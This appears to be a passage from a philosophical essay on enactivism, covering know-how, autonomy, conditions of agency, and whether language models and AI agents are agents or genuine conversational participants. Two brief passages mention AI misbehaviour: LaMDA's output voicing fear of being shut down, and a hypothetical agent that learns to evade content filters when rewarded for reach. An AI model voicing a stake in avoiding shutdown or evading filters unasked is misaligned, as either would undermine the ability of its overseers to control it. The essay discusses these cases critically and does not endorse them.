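Radical enactivists emphasize the diachronic way. A child's walking depends on legs and a sense of balance that evolved over many generations, and on the child's own development. This history determines what counts as walking successfully, but people can still find new ways of crossing a stream. Rolla and Huffermann suggest supplementing the selection of bodily traits with niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and pass them on to their offspring, as beavers do with dams.

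*Linguistic Bodies* emphasizes the synchronic way, which it explains by participatory sense-making, the joint regulation of an encounter by its participants. A toddler who picks up a toy that a caretaker has left in view interacts only with the toy. If the caretaker holds the toy out, the offer is only part of an act, which the toddler completes or refuses. Similarly, whether a football team scores depends on what the players on both sides do, and no single player controls it. Rolla and Huffermann conclude that the team's know-how does not reduce to the sum of its players' know-how.

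Carvalho (2021), in *The shared know-how in Linguistic Bodies*, compares this with Jonathan Birch's view that shared know-how does reduce to what each participant knows how to do. For Birch, each participant knows how to perform a part of the joint act and how to predict, monitor and adjust to the others. Two people who often use a long two-handled saw together will probably do better than a new pair, and each can compensate for the other's slips. Carvalho thinks that in some cases like this the skill emerges from the interaction and belongs to the pair, while in others it belongs to the participants. He also points out difficulties with assigning know-how to the group. People sometimes reasonably blame one player for a failed attack, and if the group has know-how of its own, one may wonder whether it has experiences too. The saw example does not seem to show which view is right, because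 an experienced pair would also do better if each had simply learned to respond to the other, as Birch would say.

Calling both forms "shared" raises a further problem. A frog inherits its ability to catch flies from its ancestors, but it doesn't catch flies with them. In the diachronic case, other individuals help to explain why the standard exists, whereas in the synchronic case they take part in the performance. The football example is supposed to show that shared know-how does not reduce to individual know-how, but it doesn't show this for the frog's ability. Rolla and Huffermann's conclusion that the norms of know-how are "irreducibly shared" would need a separate argument for inherited abilities.

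### Stable success without know-how

A case from Katherine Hawley, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggests that stable success is not enough for know-how. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet, which infuriates him. She succeeds every time she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him.

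Rolla and Huffermann could say that Susie's success isn't stable, because it would end if she put the packet away. But the gymnast would also fail on rocks. Without a principle for choosing the range of conditions, one can make almost any success look stable or unstable. A better reply uses the internal norms. Susie is not sensitive to what makes her action work. If Joe stayed calm one day, she would blow more smoke at him and not think to tap louder. So sensitivity to norms has to be a separate requirement, though the fourth step may suggest that it is merely a consequence of stable success.

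Luck raises another difficulty. In a case from Yuri Cath, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual that gives correct instructions for this task, although its disgruntled author filled the rest with misleading ones. By the stability criterion, Charlie knows how to change a bulb because he will do it reliably from now on, and Cath agrees that he knows how. But Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, describe cases in which this kind of luck seems to undermine know-how, and report experiments that support this judgement. An earlier experimental study had mixed results. If Pavese and colleagues are right, the know-how people ascribe to each other depends on how they acquired it as well as on how well they now perform. This would matter less for basic cognition, such as a frog's snapping at flies, which does not come from a true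 belief picked up from an unreliable source.

Thermostats are a harder test. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C through cold nights and despite open windows, and not by luck. If stable success were enough, it would have know-how and therefore basic content. In *Contentless basic minds*, Rolla discusses Chemero's contrast between dispositions and abilities. Sugar always dissolves in water under suitable conditions, while a person who can walk may still fall over, so abilities have a normative side that mere dispositions lack. This contrast doesn't exclude the thermostat, which can also malfunction. Rolla instead follows the philosopher Alan Millar in holding that an ability always succeeds if the agent properly exercises it in the right circumstances, and that the person who falls has failed to exercise it. That makes abilities look more like solubility, so the thermostat becomes harder to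 exclude.

The requirement of sensitivity better distinguishes a thermostat from a skilled agent. A thermostat responds to the temperature but not to whether its way of controlling the temperature works. If someone wires it backwards, it will keep heating a hot room, whereas a gymnast who keeps rotating too far will change her technique. In his paper on weightlifting, Rolla calls the account of know-how as stable success incomplete and adds a similar requirement, that know-how must also transform the agent. Toddlers learning to walk, for example, try many patterns of muscle activation and keep the efficient ones, and practice changes their bodies so that walking takes less effort.

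An ordinary thermostat never improves in this way, but some thermostats learn how long a house takes to warm up and correct their timing, and so modify their own way of acting in response to their errors. Rolla and Huffermann could still exclude such a device by denying that it is an agent or that the norms are its own, but their definition of know-how presupposes agents and includes no criteria for being one. Andrade Junior and Silva ask why enactivists exclude artificial systems for not being biological, since this seems to judge them by their origin rather than their conduct. The question is especially pressing for Rolla and Huffermann because they define know-how by what agents do.

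### Whether basic content is more than a name

Rolla and Huffermann concede that their defence of basic content is "a terminological revision about what should be called 'contentful'". Rolla's earlier work suggests that this is largely true. In 2017 he explained perceptual knowledge by abilities that succeed and could not easily have failed, such as locating a cup of coffee by turning one's head. Success and protection from luck are also the main ingredients of the 2021 definition, yet the title of the earlier paper calls basic minds *contentless*.

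The new name is useful because it makes explicit that basic cognition has norms and gives the three levels something in common. Rolla and Huffermann also think it helps radical enactivists answer Thompson, who complained that they ignore the non-representational content of skilled action. But Thompson used "content" to mean the way things appear to the agent, and Rolla and Huffermann leave open whether basic content is compatible with that. They have shown that radical enactivists can use the word, but not yet that their view can accommodate what Thompson meant by it.

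Andrade Junior and Silva raise a related worry about enactivism in general, and especially about its autonomy-based form, that "cognition" might just be a new name for the processes by which organisms regulate themselves. A similar worry applies to basic content. Digestion is also regularly successful under varying conditions, since a stomach adjusts to what is in it, and it can fail. If digestion has basic content, the term covers much that nobody would call mental. If it doesn't, this must be because digestion is not something an agent does, so the account again depends on the notion of an agent.

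A further question is what basic content is about. A somersault succeeds if the body rotates fully around its horizontal axis, but it isn't obviously about anything. Reaching for a cup is a better example because its success condition includes the object the movement is directed at. But we can specify that condition only after deciding what the movement was for, which is what was unclear when the frog snapped at a pellet. Rolla and Huffermann take directedness from radical enactivists, so their notion of basic content presupposes an account of directedness rather than supplying one. Any uncertainty about the target is therefore also uncertainty about the success condition.

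Another difficulty is that Rolla and Huffermann describe basic content in two ways. In some passages it consists of success conditions, which an action has whether or not it meets them. In others it is the "open-ended outcome" of stable and successful engagement, which suggests that a failed action has none. If the woman walks to her old house, the second reading implies that her walk lacks basic content, although she is clearly trying to get home. Basic content then cannot explain what went wrong, because it is absent whenever an action fails. The first reading suits the argument better and fits the general idea that content is what an activity is assessed against.

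### From success to accuracy

The scheme presents accuracy conditions as success conditions with something added. But neither success nor accuracy guarantees the other. The woman may get home with a bad map because its errors are all in another part of town, or get lost with a perfect one because she misreads it. A map that nobody has ever used can also be accurate. If accuracy were a special case of success in action, it would be hard to see how a map could be accurate without anyone succeeding by using it.

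Rolla and Huffermann might answer that the general practice of making and using maps has to succeed, not each use of a map. This is more plausible, since people presumably began to care about accuracy because accurate maps usually helped them get where they were going. The claim would then be that accuracy grew out of success. Hutto and Myin could share this historical hypothesis, which would need support from evidence about how mapping and similar practices developed.

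The added ingredient also needs more explanation. Isomorphism, like covariation, is symmetric, so something else must explain why a mismatch between map and town is an error in the map. The obvious candidate is use, since people correct the map when it misleads them. But Miłkowski calls almost exactly this combination of structure and use a representation and allows it inside the head, whereas Hutto and Myin deny that it is enough for content anywhere.

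Rolla and Huffermann have to choose between these views. If isomorphism and successful use are enough, a map in an animal's brain could have accuracy conditions, and the hard problem of content would have a solution that radical enactivists reject. If social practices are also needed, those practices explain accuracy and isomorphism explains little. Rolla and Huffermann mention isomorphism only as one possible addition and say that their scheme is compatible with the social account. The scheme therefore shows where an explanation of accuracy is needed but does not provide one.

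The step to truth has the same weakness. A lie can succeed because it is false. If the woman distrusts the visitor and sends him the wrong way, her statement does what she wanted, and it would still have been false if he had ignored it. Adding syntax to successful communication does not explain how statements can also be assessed as true or false. *Linguistic Bodies* describes how a gesture two people use to pass each other in a corridor, such as one meaning "you go first", can spread to other situations and become part of a repertoire. On this account, such repertoires grow more like grammar over time. That might explain where some syntax comes from. But "you go first" can only be appropriate or inappropriate, and a larger and more orderly set of such gestures would not obviously contain one that was true.

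Enactivists are still working on this transition. In *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, Heras-Escribano (2025) tries to explain the continuity between basic and contentful intentionality without appealing to representations. He combines ecological psychology with social norms whose function is not descriptive. Ecological psychology explains perception by the opportunities for action, or *affordances*, that surroundings offer an animal. Rolla and Huffermann left affordances out because they thought the relation between ecological psychology and enactivism needed separate treatment.

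## Self-maintenance as the source of meaning

Autonomy-based enactivism, which Varela founded and Thompson and Di Paolo developed, tries to explain what makes something an agent and how its norms can be its own, both of which Rolla and Huffermann take for granted. Its central claim is that a system that has to maintain itself thereby gives things in its surroundings a value. Sucrose, for example, is food only in relation to the metabolism of a bacterium or an animal that needs it. Enactivists regard the difference between what helps and what harms a living thing as the first form of meaning.

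On this view, norms come from how an organism is organized now, whereas teleosemantics and radical enactivism ground them in its history. A frog that snaps at a pellet spends energy and gains nothing that keeps it alive. That would be true even if the frog had just come into existence by chance and had no ancestors. So an autonomy-based enactivist doesn't have to settle whether selection favoured snapping at flies or at small dark things before saying that the frog failed.

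### Closure, precariousness and adaptivity

People draw the boundaries of most systems. Geographers decide where a river becomes an estuary, and an engineer decides whether a robot's charger is part of the robot. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) argue that a living body is different because it makes and repairs itself, and so produces the distinction between itself and its surroundings. The test they describe for finding such systems requires no judgement about purposes.

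The test begins with *operational closure*. A scientist observes a set of processes and interferes with them one at a time. Some interventions only alter another process, as when turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature of the room. Others stop it, as when unplugging the air conditioner ends the regulation of temperature. The running of the air conditioner is then an *enabling condition* of the regulation, and the scientist draws an arrow from the first to the second. A set of processes has operational closure if each receives at least one arrow from another member of the set and sends at least one to another member.

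In a bacterium, the membrane holds the catalysts together. Without it they would drift apart, and the reactions inside the cell would slow down or stop. The reactions in turn produce the material that repairs the membrane, so each depends on the other. A network with this kind of closure can still depend on things outside it. A bacterium needs sugar, for example, but it doesn't keep the sugar in existence, so the sugar lies outside the network. The loop doesn't depend on how anyone describes the cell, though a scientist who never looks at the membrane will miss it.

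Closure alone is easy to find. Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst have argued that even a physical Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, has it. Di Paolo and Thompson's own example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to their neighbours' states. When the grid settles down, each cell's resting state depends on the others, which is a trivial form of closure. They therefore add *precariousness*, which requires that each process would stop or run down without the network's support. If something outside the network would keep a process going anyway, that process is not precarious. A bacterium's membrane falls apart when its metabolism stops, and its metabolism stops when the membrane bursts. The bacterium is always decaying, and it lasts only because its processes counteract each other's tendency to stop. Enactivists call a system autonomous when it has both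 closure and precariousness.

Precariousness is also the part of the definition that is hardest for computers to meet. A programmer can simulate a cell by letting a variable called "energy" fall unless a simulated metabolism replenishes it. But the computer stores and updates the variable whether its value is high or low, so nothing in the simulation depends on the simulated cell's success in the way that a real cell's membrane depends on its metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson conclude that a computational model can only partly capture precariousness, and that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous. They leave open whether some other artificial system could be.

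A system could meet both requirements and still survive only because its surroundings happened to stay stable. *Adaptivity* is a system's ability to register whether conditions are improving or deteriorating and to regulate its own processes accordingly. A bacterium keeps swimming when it senses that the sugar around it is increasing, and otherwise tumbles until it faces another way. Enactivists call this regulation sense-making.

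Experiments on bacteria give the idea some support. Di Paolo and Thompson cite findings that in some species, hunger affects whether a bacterium follows a chemical gradient, which biologists long assumed it did not. Indigestible molecules that excite the same sensors as a nutrient do not attract these bacteria. When researchers block the digestion of one nutrient, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. When another digestible substance is present, they stop pursuing any of the attractants studied. Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several such effects in a simulation in which metabolism directly modulates swimming.

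In these species, sugar affects behaviour partly through its contribution to self-maintenance, as one would expect from the theory. Other bacteria may follow their sensors towards a molecule they cannot digest. Enactivists can call this a failure *for the bacterium*, since it uses energy and gets none back. But the bacterium regulates its behaviour by a proxy for what is good for it, and cannot detect when that proxy is wrong.

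### From metabolism to habits

If all norms came from metabolism, much human activity would be hard to explain. A violinist who plays a wrong note is no less healthy for it, and a hunger striker acts intelligently against their own survival. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) therefore doesn't restrict autonomy to chemistry. Its definition requires a network of interdependent processes, which could be formed by processes such as patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops and social habits.

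Self-maintenance at the level of behaviour is called sensorimotor autonomy, and it is built from habits. Each time a cyclist takes a corner, she strengthens the connections in her brain that make her take corners that way. The habit thus partly sustains itself, and it fades if she stops cycling. Habits also depend on each other. Cycling to work depends on keeping one's balance, glancing over one's shoulder and getting up on time. If an injury disrupts such a network, the person adjusts some habits to save the rest. The norm at this level is roughly to remain able to act coherently. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use their own work as an example. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because it belongs to a paper, which in turn belongs to a set of interests and plans that make up who they are.

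In one experiment, researchers let a simulated two-wheeled robot steer towards a light and recorded its sensor readings. They then played the recording to an identical robot whose movements had no effect on its input. The activity in the second robot's controller soon diverged from the first's, although both received the same input. The first robot's movements had helped sustain the pattern of activity that steered it. The robot had nothing close to a network of habits, but the experiment shows that a closed loop can run through behaviour instead of metabolism.

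A non-living system would be most likely to qualify at this level. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* also notes that their conditions don't mention being alive, and uses enactivist ideas of autonomy to ask whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. A physical constraint remains. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and bases it throughout on systems far from equilibrium, which last only while something keeps them going.

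The extension makes the theory fit human life better but the link between self-maintenance and value less obvious. Nail-biting sustains itself by repetition, yet many people who bite their nails would be glad to stop, so what is good for the habit is not necessarily good for the person. Enactivists can answer that the norm comes from the whole network of habits, in which nail-biting conflicts with others. They would then need to explain how such conflicts determine what is better for the network, and "remaining able to act coherently" is a much vaguer standard than staying alive.

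### Three conditions of agency

Most definitions of agency describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. Barandiaran and colleagues derive three conditions from this description, and they consider these conditions individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

*Individuality* requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A clock counts as one thing because people use it to tell the time. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. So some systems must be individuals without needing an observer.

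*Normativity* requires that the system regulate its interactions by norms that arise from its own organization. An agent can fail to meet these norms, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Norms may also come partly from society, provided that the individual adopts them, acts according to them, and is affected by succeeding or failing.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is harder to define than it seems. The agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Nor is it enough to measure which side influences the other more. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent, with gravity in control of both. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the difference in who changes the terms of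 the interaction. If *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact, then:

- dS/dt = F(S, E), given Q
- dE/dt = G(S, E), given Q
- Δp = H(S), for some condition p in Q, during a limited period

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side changes the other. The third is asymmetrical because the agent's state changes one of the conditions. By pushing off from the rock, the diver stops interacting with solid ground and starts interacting with air and gravity. She does not need to control the fall after that.

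Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in molecules by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
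| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten's need for warmth is its own, but its mother does the warming. The tremor comes from the person, but it doesn't serve or violate any norm of theirs. A critic might say that the three conditions were chosen to match intuitions about such cases. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a single kind of organization produces all three: an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment. This is a good reply for living things, but it is less clear that the conditions must also occur together in machines.

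### Language models as interlocutor automata

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They accept that a language model would easily count as an agent if agency meant drawing inferences from representations of the world. They also accept that the models do things that until recently were thought to require a human mind. But a bacterium is an agent and does none of these things, so Barandiaran and Almendros look at how the system is organized instead of how well it performs.

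By enactivist criteria, a language model lacks individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. People build it and keep it running, and answering a question doesn't change its weights. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the text it processes changes with each word, the weights are a fixed set of operations, and the hardware could run any other program just as well.

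The models lack normativity because nothing is at stake for them. Developers choose the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, and the model wouldn't fall apart if it scored badly. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that a model can often find errors in its previous answer when a user asks, but otherwise carries on despite them. The outputs still have the structure of purposeful action because people wrote the training texts for their own purposes, and further training keeps the outputs within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call the models "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but not purposeful.

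Language models only partly fail the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and then responds passively. But every word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the conditions that determine its later output.

The additions that turn a model into an AI agent increase this effect. Memory feeds summaries of earlier work back into the model, and tools give it something like a body and an environment. With planning methods, the model writes out its steps before taking them, and with self-evaluation, it criticizes and revises the result. Developers can also connect several agents that check each other's work. Barandiaran and Almendros think these additions make a model less purely reactive but don't give it individuality or norms of its own.

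They compare a language model with external memory to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Leonard is still an agent, so dependence on notes can't be what disqualifies the model. They think the model lacks something Leonard has, a life that his notes help him to continue.

An *automaton*, in their terminology, can carry out complicated operations without supervision but can't define its own identity or norms. A machine translating a letter performs an operation, whereas a person doing the same task performs an action. They call language models *interlocutor automata* because "interlocutor" can mean either a participant in a conversation or a go-between. The models converse with their users and also connect them with what other people have written. In this second role a model is a "library-that-talks".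 The conversation can be real for the user, who responds as if somebody were there. This is much like imagining a friend's replies, except that the model's replies come from outside the user.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as having agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros argue the reverse, that the models embody the collective intelligence of the people who wrote the texts but lack agency. They also dislike the phrase "stochastic parrots" because parrots are agents.

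### The long-running agents of 2026

Barandiaran and Almendros's paper covers systems up to the middle of 2025, and its claims about performance are out of date. They reported that AI agents scored far below humans on tests of multi-step tasks, and warned that small errors accumulate, so that a recipe followed with 98% accuracy can still leave a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also test and correct their own work without being asked, which weakens the behavioural argument that models never notice their mistakes. But the paper's verdict on agency rests mainly on how systems are organized, so it has to be checked against the organization of newer agents.

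Suppose an agent spends a week writing a large program and keeps notes on its progress. The work produces the notes, and the agent needs the notes to keep track of the work, so the two form a closed loop. Whether the loop is precarious depends on what we take its parts to be. The activity of working on this program would stop without the notes, but neither the model nor the notes would deteriorate without the other. The files stay on the disk, and the model can run on any other input. If a user pauses the agent for a month, it resumes where it left off, because nothing in it needed upkeep in the meantime. An enactivist would probably call this closure as trivial as that of the cellular automaton. The agent's dependence on servers and electricity would not be the reason, since a plant also depends on the sun.

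The agent comes closer to meeting the normativity condition than a chatbot does. When its program fails a test, it changes the program, so it is sensitive to a standard. Barandiaran and colleagues allow an agent to take over norms from others, but only if success or failure affects it, and a failed task usually leaves the model unchanged. A harder case would be an agent that had to earn the fees for its own computing and was switched off by its operator when the money ran out. Its work would keep it going, and failure would end it. An enactivist could reply that failure would end the agent only because of the operator's rule, which the operator could waive. A zookeeper also decides whether an animal eats, but nobody can waive the animal's need for food.

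Interactional asymmetry is the condition that long-running agents meet best. They decide when to run a program or start another agent, and they write instructions that they will read later. These actions repeatedly change the terms on which the agents interact with their surroundings, as the definition requires.

Sensorimotor autonomy requires no metabolism, but deployed agents and robot policies don't obviously have it. Most have fixed weights, so giving the same kind of answer a million times doesn't strengthen the tendency to give it, and never using a skill doesn't weaken it. Because these tendencies don't depend on their own exercise, they are not habits in the relevant sense. A robot that kept learning from its own activity would be a better candidate, particularly if it lost the skills it didn't use and had to protect those that others depended on. Barandiaran and Almendros do not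 rule out genuine digital agency.

### Circles, arrows and candle flames

All of this assumes that self-maintenance can give a system a meaningful world. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that enactivists haven't shown this. They compare autonomy-based enactivism with the theory it developed from, that of Humberto Maturana, Varela's teacher and collaborator. Maturana also described organisms as closed systems, but he concluded that they have no goals and that their environment exists only for an observer.

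Villalobos and Ward's argument begins with a loop in which a bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. The environment is a link in this loop like any other. The loop has no beginning, end or direction, so nothing in it makes the bacterium directed at the sugar rather than the sugar at the bacterium. Observers see a direction because they are in the part of the loop outside the organism.

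Enactivists might answer that a bacterium responds selectively, to sugar but not to everything around it. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too, since it needs oxygen and is unaffected by argon, yet nobody thinks that oxygen matters *to the flame*. Hot water is also selective, drawing material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag. Villalobos and Ward argue that if neither circular organization nor selective response amounts to directedness, enactivists need to explain why the two together should.

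The best reply starts by distinguishing two kinds of loop. Villalobos and Ward's loop includes every causal influence between organism and environment, while Di Paolo and Thompson's test counts only enabling relations between processes that sustain each other. The sugar sustains the bacterium but isn't sustained by it, so the test separates them without an observer having to choose the boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues also grant that the exchange between agent and environment is symmetrical. They claim only that the agent sometimes changes its conditions, as the diver does.

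The remaining counterexample, the flame, is better than it first appears. Its heat vaporizes the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat, so its processes arguably form a precarious, closed network. But a flame isn't adaptive, because it doesn't detect that its oxygen is running low and change its behaviour in response. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but don't discuss it, although it supplies much of the explanation they ask for. Precarious closure makes what keeps the system going a standard that nobody outside the system has chosen, and adaptivity makes the system sensitive to that standard. A flame has such a standard but isn't sensitive to it, while a thermostat is sensitive to a temperature that somebody else chose. A bacterium has its own standard and is sensitive to it, so its norms are internal in both of the senses that Rolla and Huffermann's account conflates.

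The reply explains why the combination matters, but it leaves two gaps. First, it doesn't justify the step from "this keeps the system going" to "this is good for the system". Maturana could accept every fact about the bacterium's regulation and still decline to take that step. Second, it doesn't settle what the bacterium is directed at. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that, from the bacterium's own point of view, there is no gradient in space, only a concentration that rises and falls as it swims. If the bacterium is directed at anything, it may be at "more of this" rather than at sugar in a particular place. Self-maintenance seems better at explaining why things go well or badly for an organism than what the organism is directed at.

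The objection also affects the verdict on language models. Barandiaran and Almendros infer that because the models don't maintain themselves, they have no purposes of their own. Maturana would say that neither models nor bacteria have purposes. But anyone who accepts Villalobos and Ward's argument and is sure that humans have purposes needs another explanation of where those purposes come from, and can't assume that machines lack whatever gives humans purposes.

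## Language as an activity shared between living agents

Self-maintenance might explain why sugar matters to a bacterium, but not why "sugar" is the right word for what is in a bowl. In *Linguistic Bodies*, Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher argue that further norms arise when self-maintaining agents interact, and that language is a highly developed way of managing these interactions. They call it "languaging", Maturana's word, because they regard it as something people do together rather than a stock of signs that each person draws on.

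### From a corridor to a conversation

Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014), in *From participatory sense-making to language*, had already set out most of the steps. They begin with two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each moves aside to let the other pass, and they block each other again. Each move is sensible by itself, but together they prolong an encounter that both want to end. Cuffari and colleagues conclude that the encounter has norms of its own, which can conflict with those of the participants.

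This first stage requires only that the participants be autonomous in the enactivist sense, so that the encounter can frustrate them, and that each affect what the other does. They don't have to be friendly or even know that they are dealing with somebody. In an experiment by Auvray and colleagues that the paper cites, two people in separate rooms each moved a sensor along a virtual line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it met the other person's sensor, a fixed object or a "shadow" that copied the other person's movements. When asked to click on each other's sensors, they clicked on these most often, even though individually they couldn't reliably tell the sensor from the shadow. This is probably because two people who are both searching keep running into each other, while a shadow doesn't respond to contact.

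The two people in the corridor have to regulate the encounter jointly to get past each other. One waves the other ahead, and the other goes. The wave is a partial act because it needs someone else to complete it, like holding out a toy to a child. If it works, they can use it again, and they learn which acts can replace it (a nod, for instance) and which acts complete it. Learning this requires participants who change with experience.

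Some acts then come to regulate other acts. A Japanese woman offers her card with both hands, and a Western visitor reaches for it with one. She smiles, keeps hold of the card and looks at his other hand. Her look corrects his act, and it can do this well or badly, since he might not notice a very subtle look. An act like his one-handed reach can now be wrong by a standard that other acts have set, even if it would have got him the card.

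People who meet often can rely on private signals, but strangers need acts that make the expected response obvious. For example, someone who raises open palms towards a person coming too close is making a weakened push, which can turn into a real one. Such acts are portable, meaning they work with new partners. As people move between groups, portable acts become conventions, and what each act means comes to depend on the other acts. This step requires a community as well as a good memory.

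Conventions also let a participant dominate an encounter through acts, such as orders, that allow only one acceptable reply. If one side always gives the orders, the other loses its autonomy or leaves. Taking turns can resolve this, but each participant has to recognize the other as autonomous, which at this stage means noticing how one's own control affects the other's willingness to stay. An *utterance*, whether spoken or gestured, is a turn that its producer makes and its audience completes by interpreting it. The producer finds it easiest to continue until the thought is finished, while the audience wants to know early on what kind of utterance it is and when it will end. Familiar genres such as greetings, gossip and lectures settle much of this in advance. A person who has played both roles can also play them alone, for example by talking themselves through a task. In the book's final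 step, speakers take up and rework other people's utterances, so that everyone's speech contains other voices.

Cuffari and colleagues say that the order of these steps is conceptual, not historical. Some tropical birds take turns without going through the earlier stages, but they don't count this as dialogue because the birds' turn-taking doesn't solve the problem of domination. This makes the account difficult to test, since an animal or machine with a late ability and none of the earlier ones would not refute it. They also claim only that each step is *one* way of resolving the tensions of the previous step. Their account therefore doesn't imply that a machine that takes turns is in a dialogue, or that a machine would have to reach language by the human route.

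### What text leaves out

The cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann applied this view to language models in 2024, arguing that claims about the models' linguistic abilities rest on two false assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. On their view, a model's output resembles human language in the way an airliner's flight resembles a hummingbird's.

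A case in *Letting language be* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2021) shows that data can leave out much of an interaction. The gesture researcher Simon Harrison analysed a recording of two friends in China, one of whom has brought the other money as an engagement gift. Both women know that custom requires the receiver to refuse at first, but the custom doesn't determine how they will resolve this refusal. The receiver looks away and raises her palms, and her friend swats at her hands and then pushes them. A transcript of their words would leave out most of this, and even a film would show only how one such refusal went.

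Birhane and McGann hold that language models lack the embodiment, participation and precariousness that human language involves. Their example is "algospeak", the vocabulary that people develop on platforms where software removes or hides posts containing certain words. Users write "unalive" for "kill", and find another word when the software starts to filter that one too. This is risky because a user who gets it wrong may lose an audience or contact with people in the same situation. It also works only if other users join in.

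A model can learn "unalive" from later text and invent a new code word when asked. If developers rewarded an agent for reaching many readers, it might also learn to evade the filter without being asked. So the inventiveness of algospeak is not a good reason to exclude machines. The better reason is that users have something to lose whether or not anyone has defined a reward for them.

If so much of language is missing from text, it may seem puzzling that models trained on text converse so well. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs, 2023) proposes that people use language in patterns, that written text preserves some of these patterns, and that a model can recombine them into text that makes sense to people who live by them. When Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the pandemic, it described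 growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, in an answer that reads like a real participant's. They compare such text to a collage. They also compare language to a glove that the movements of many hands have shaped and that guides the next hand in turn, which makes a language model an empty glove moved by electronics.

Durt and colleagues apply this to LaMDA, the Google model whose output to an engineer described "a very deep fear" of being shut down. A computer's fear of being shut down and the confessional tone are both film clichés. Durt and colleagues think people also string together ready-made phrases in much of their talk.

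They argue that the models' fluency has a better explanation than understanding. They explicitly do not claim to have found something that machines could never replicate, and Froese has since changed his view. The explanation works best for text whose success depends on how readers interpret it, such as the survey answer. It works less well for a program that an agent has written, tested and repaired, because whether the program runs doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. Human patterns may still explain where the agent's skill came from, but developers have also trained it on whether its attempts worked.

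The source of a model's patterns cannot disqualify it either. Children learn words that other people have already made meaningful, as *Linguistic Bodies* insists. In *Semi-Participants*, Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov overlook this when they adopt the requirement that a system develop all its meanings itself. They fault language models for inheriting meanings from human data, but by this standard no child could learn to mean anything in its first language. How a speaker goes on to use inherited words seems more important.

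### Voice, memory and shared workspaces

Birhane and McGann wrote mainly about systems that exchanged typed messages with one user at a time. Current systems also hold spoken conversations, remember their users and work alongside people on shared documents and code. Some of the objections therefore no longer apply to these systems.

A voice assistant can react to a hesitation and stop when the user interrupts. It can also get stuck with the user, like two people trying to pass in a corridor, when both fall silent to let the other speak and then both start at once. But an air conditioner and a heater with separate thermostats can get stuck too, one cooling the room while the other warms it. Enactivists would not call this an encounter between agents, because neither device has a purpose of its own for the other to frustrate. A voice and good timing therefore produce the right pattern of interaction,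 but they don't settle whether both sides are participants. In the short conference paper *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, Kartasheva denies that interactions between humans and AI are participatory sense-making in the strong sense, but finds grounds to place them at the sensorimotor level, as loops of action and perception.

Memory lets an assistant and a user develop something like private signals. A user who has once explained how to lay out the weekly figures can later ask for "the Friday thing". But the phrase usually stays in the notes about that user, and the assistant doesn't try using it with anyone else. In the human account, signals become conventions because the people who use them carry them from one group to another. Nothing in principle prevents developers from letting an assistant do the same.

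Agents in shared workspaces come closer still. An agent proposes a change that a colleague accepts or rejects, and may review the colleague's own work an hour later. These are partial acts with interchangeable roles, which Cuffari and colleagues say are part of what makes a practice shared. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov define a *full participant* as one who helps to create, negotiate and repair the norms of a practice, and they call language models *semi-participants* because the models only handle the words such practices leave behind. An agent does some of this negotiating and repairing when it points out that its team is using one label for two things and gets the label changed.

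Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov would answer that the model lacks reflexivity, the capacity to revise its own objectives, and that checking its output against fixed objectives is not enough. This is a demanding standard, since an office worker who helps improve the filing system rarely reconsiders why the office exists. They also treat semi-participation as a developmental stage that models might move beyond through self-training and closer work with humans. Their example of a failure is the question of whether one can drink from a cup with no bottom and a closed top. One can, by turning it over, and a model that gets this wrong may only need better training.

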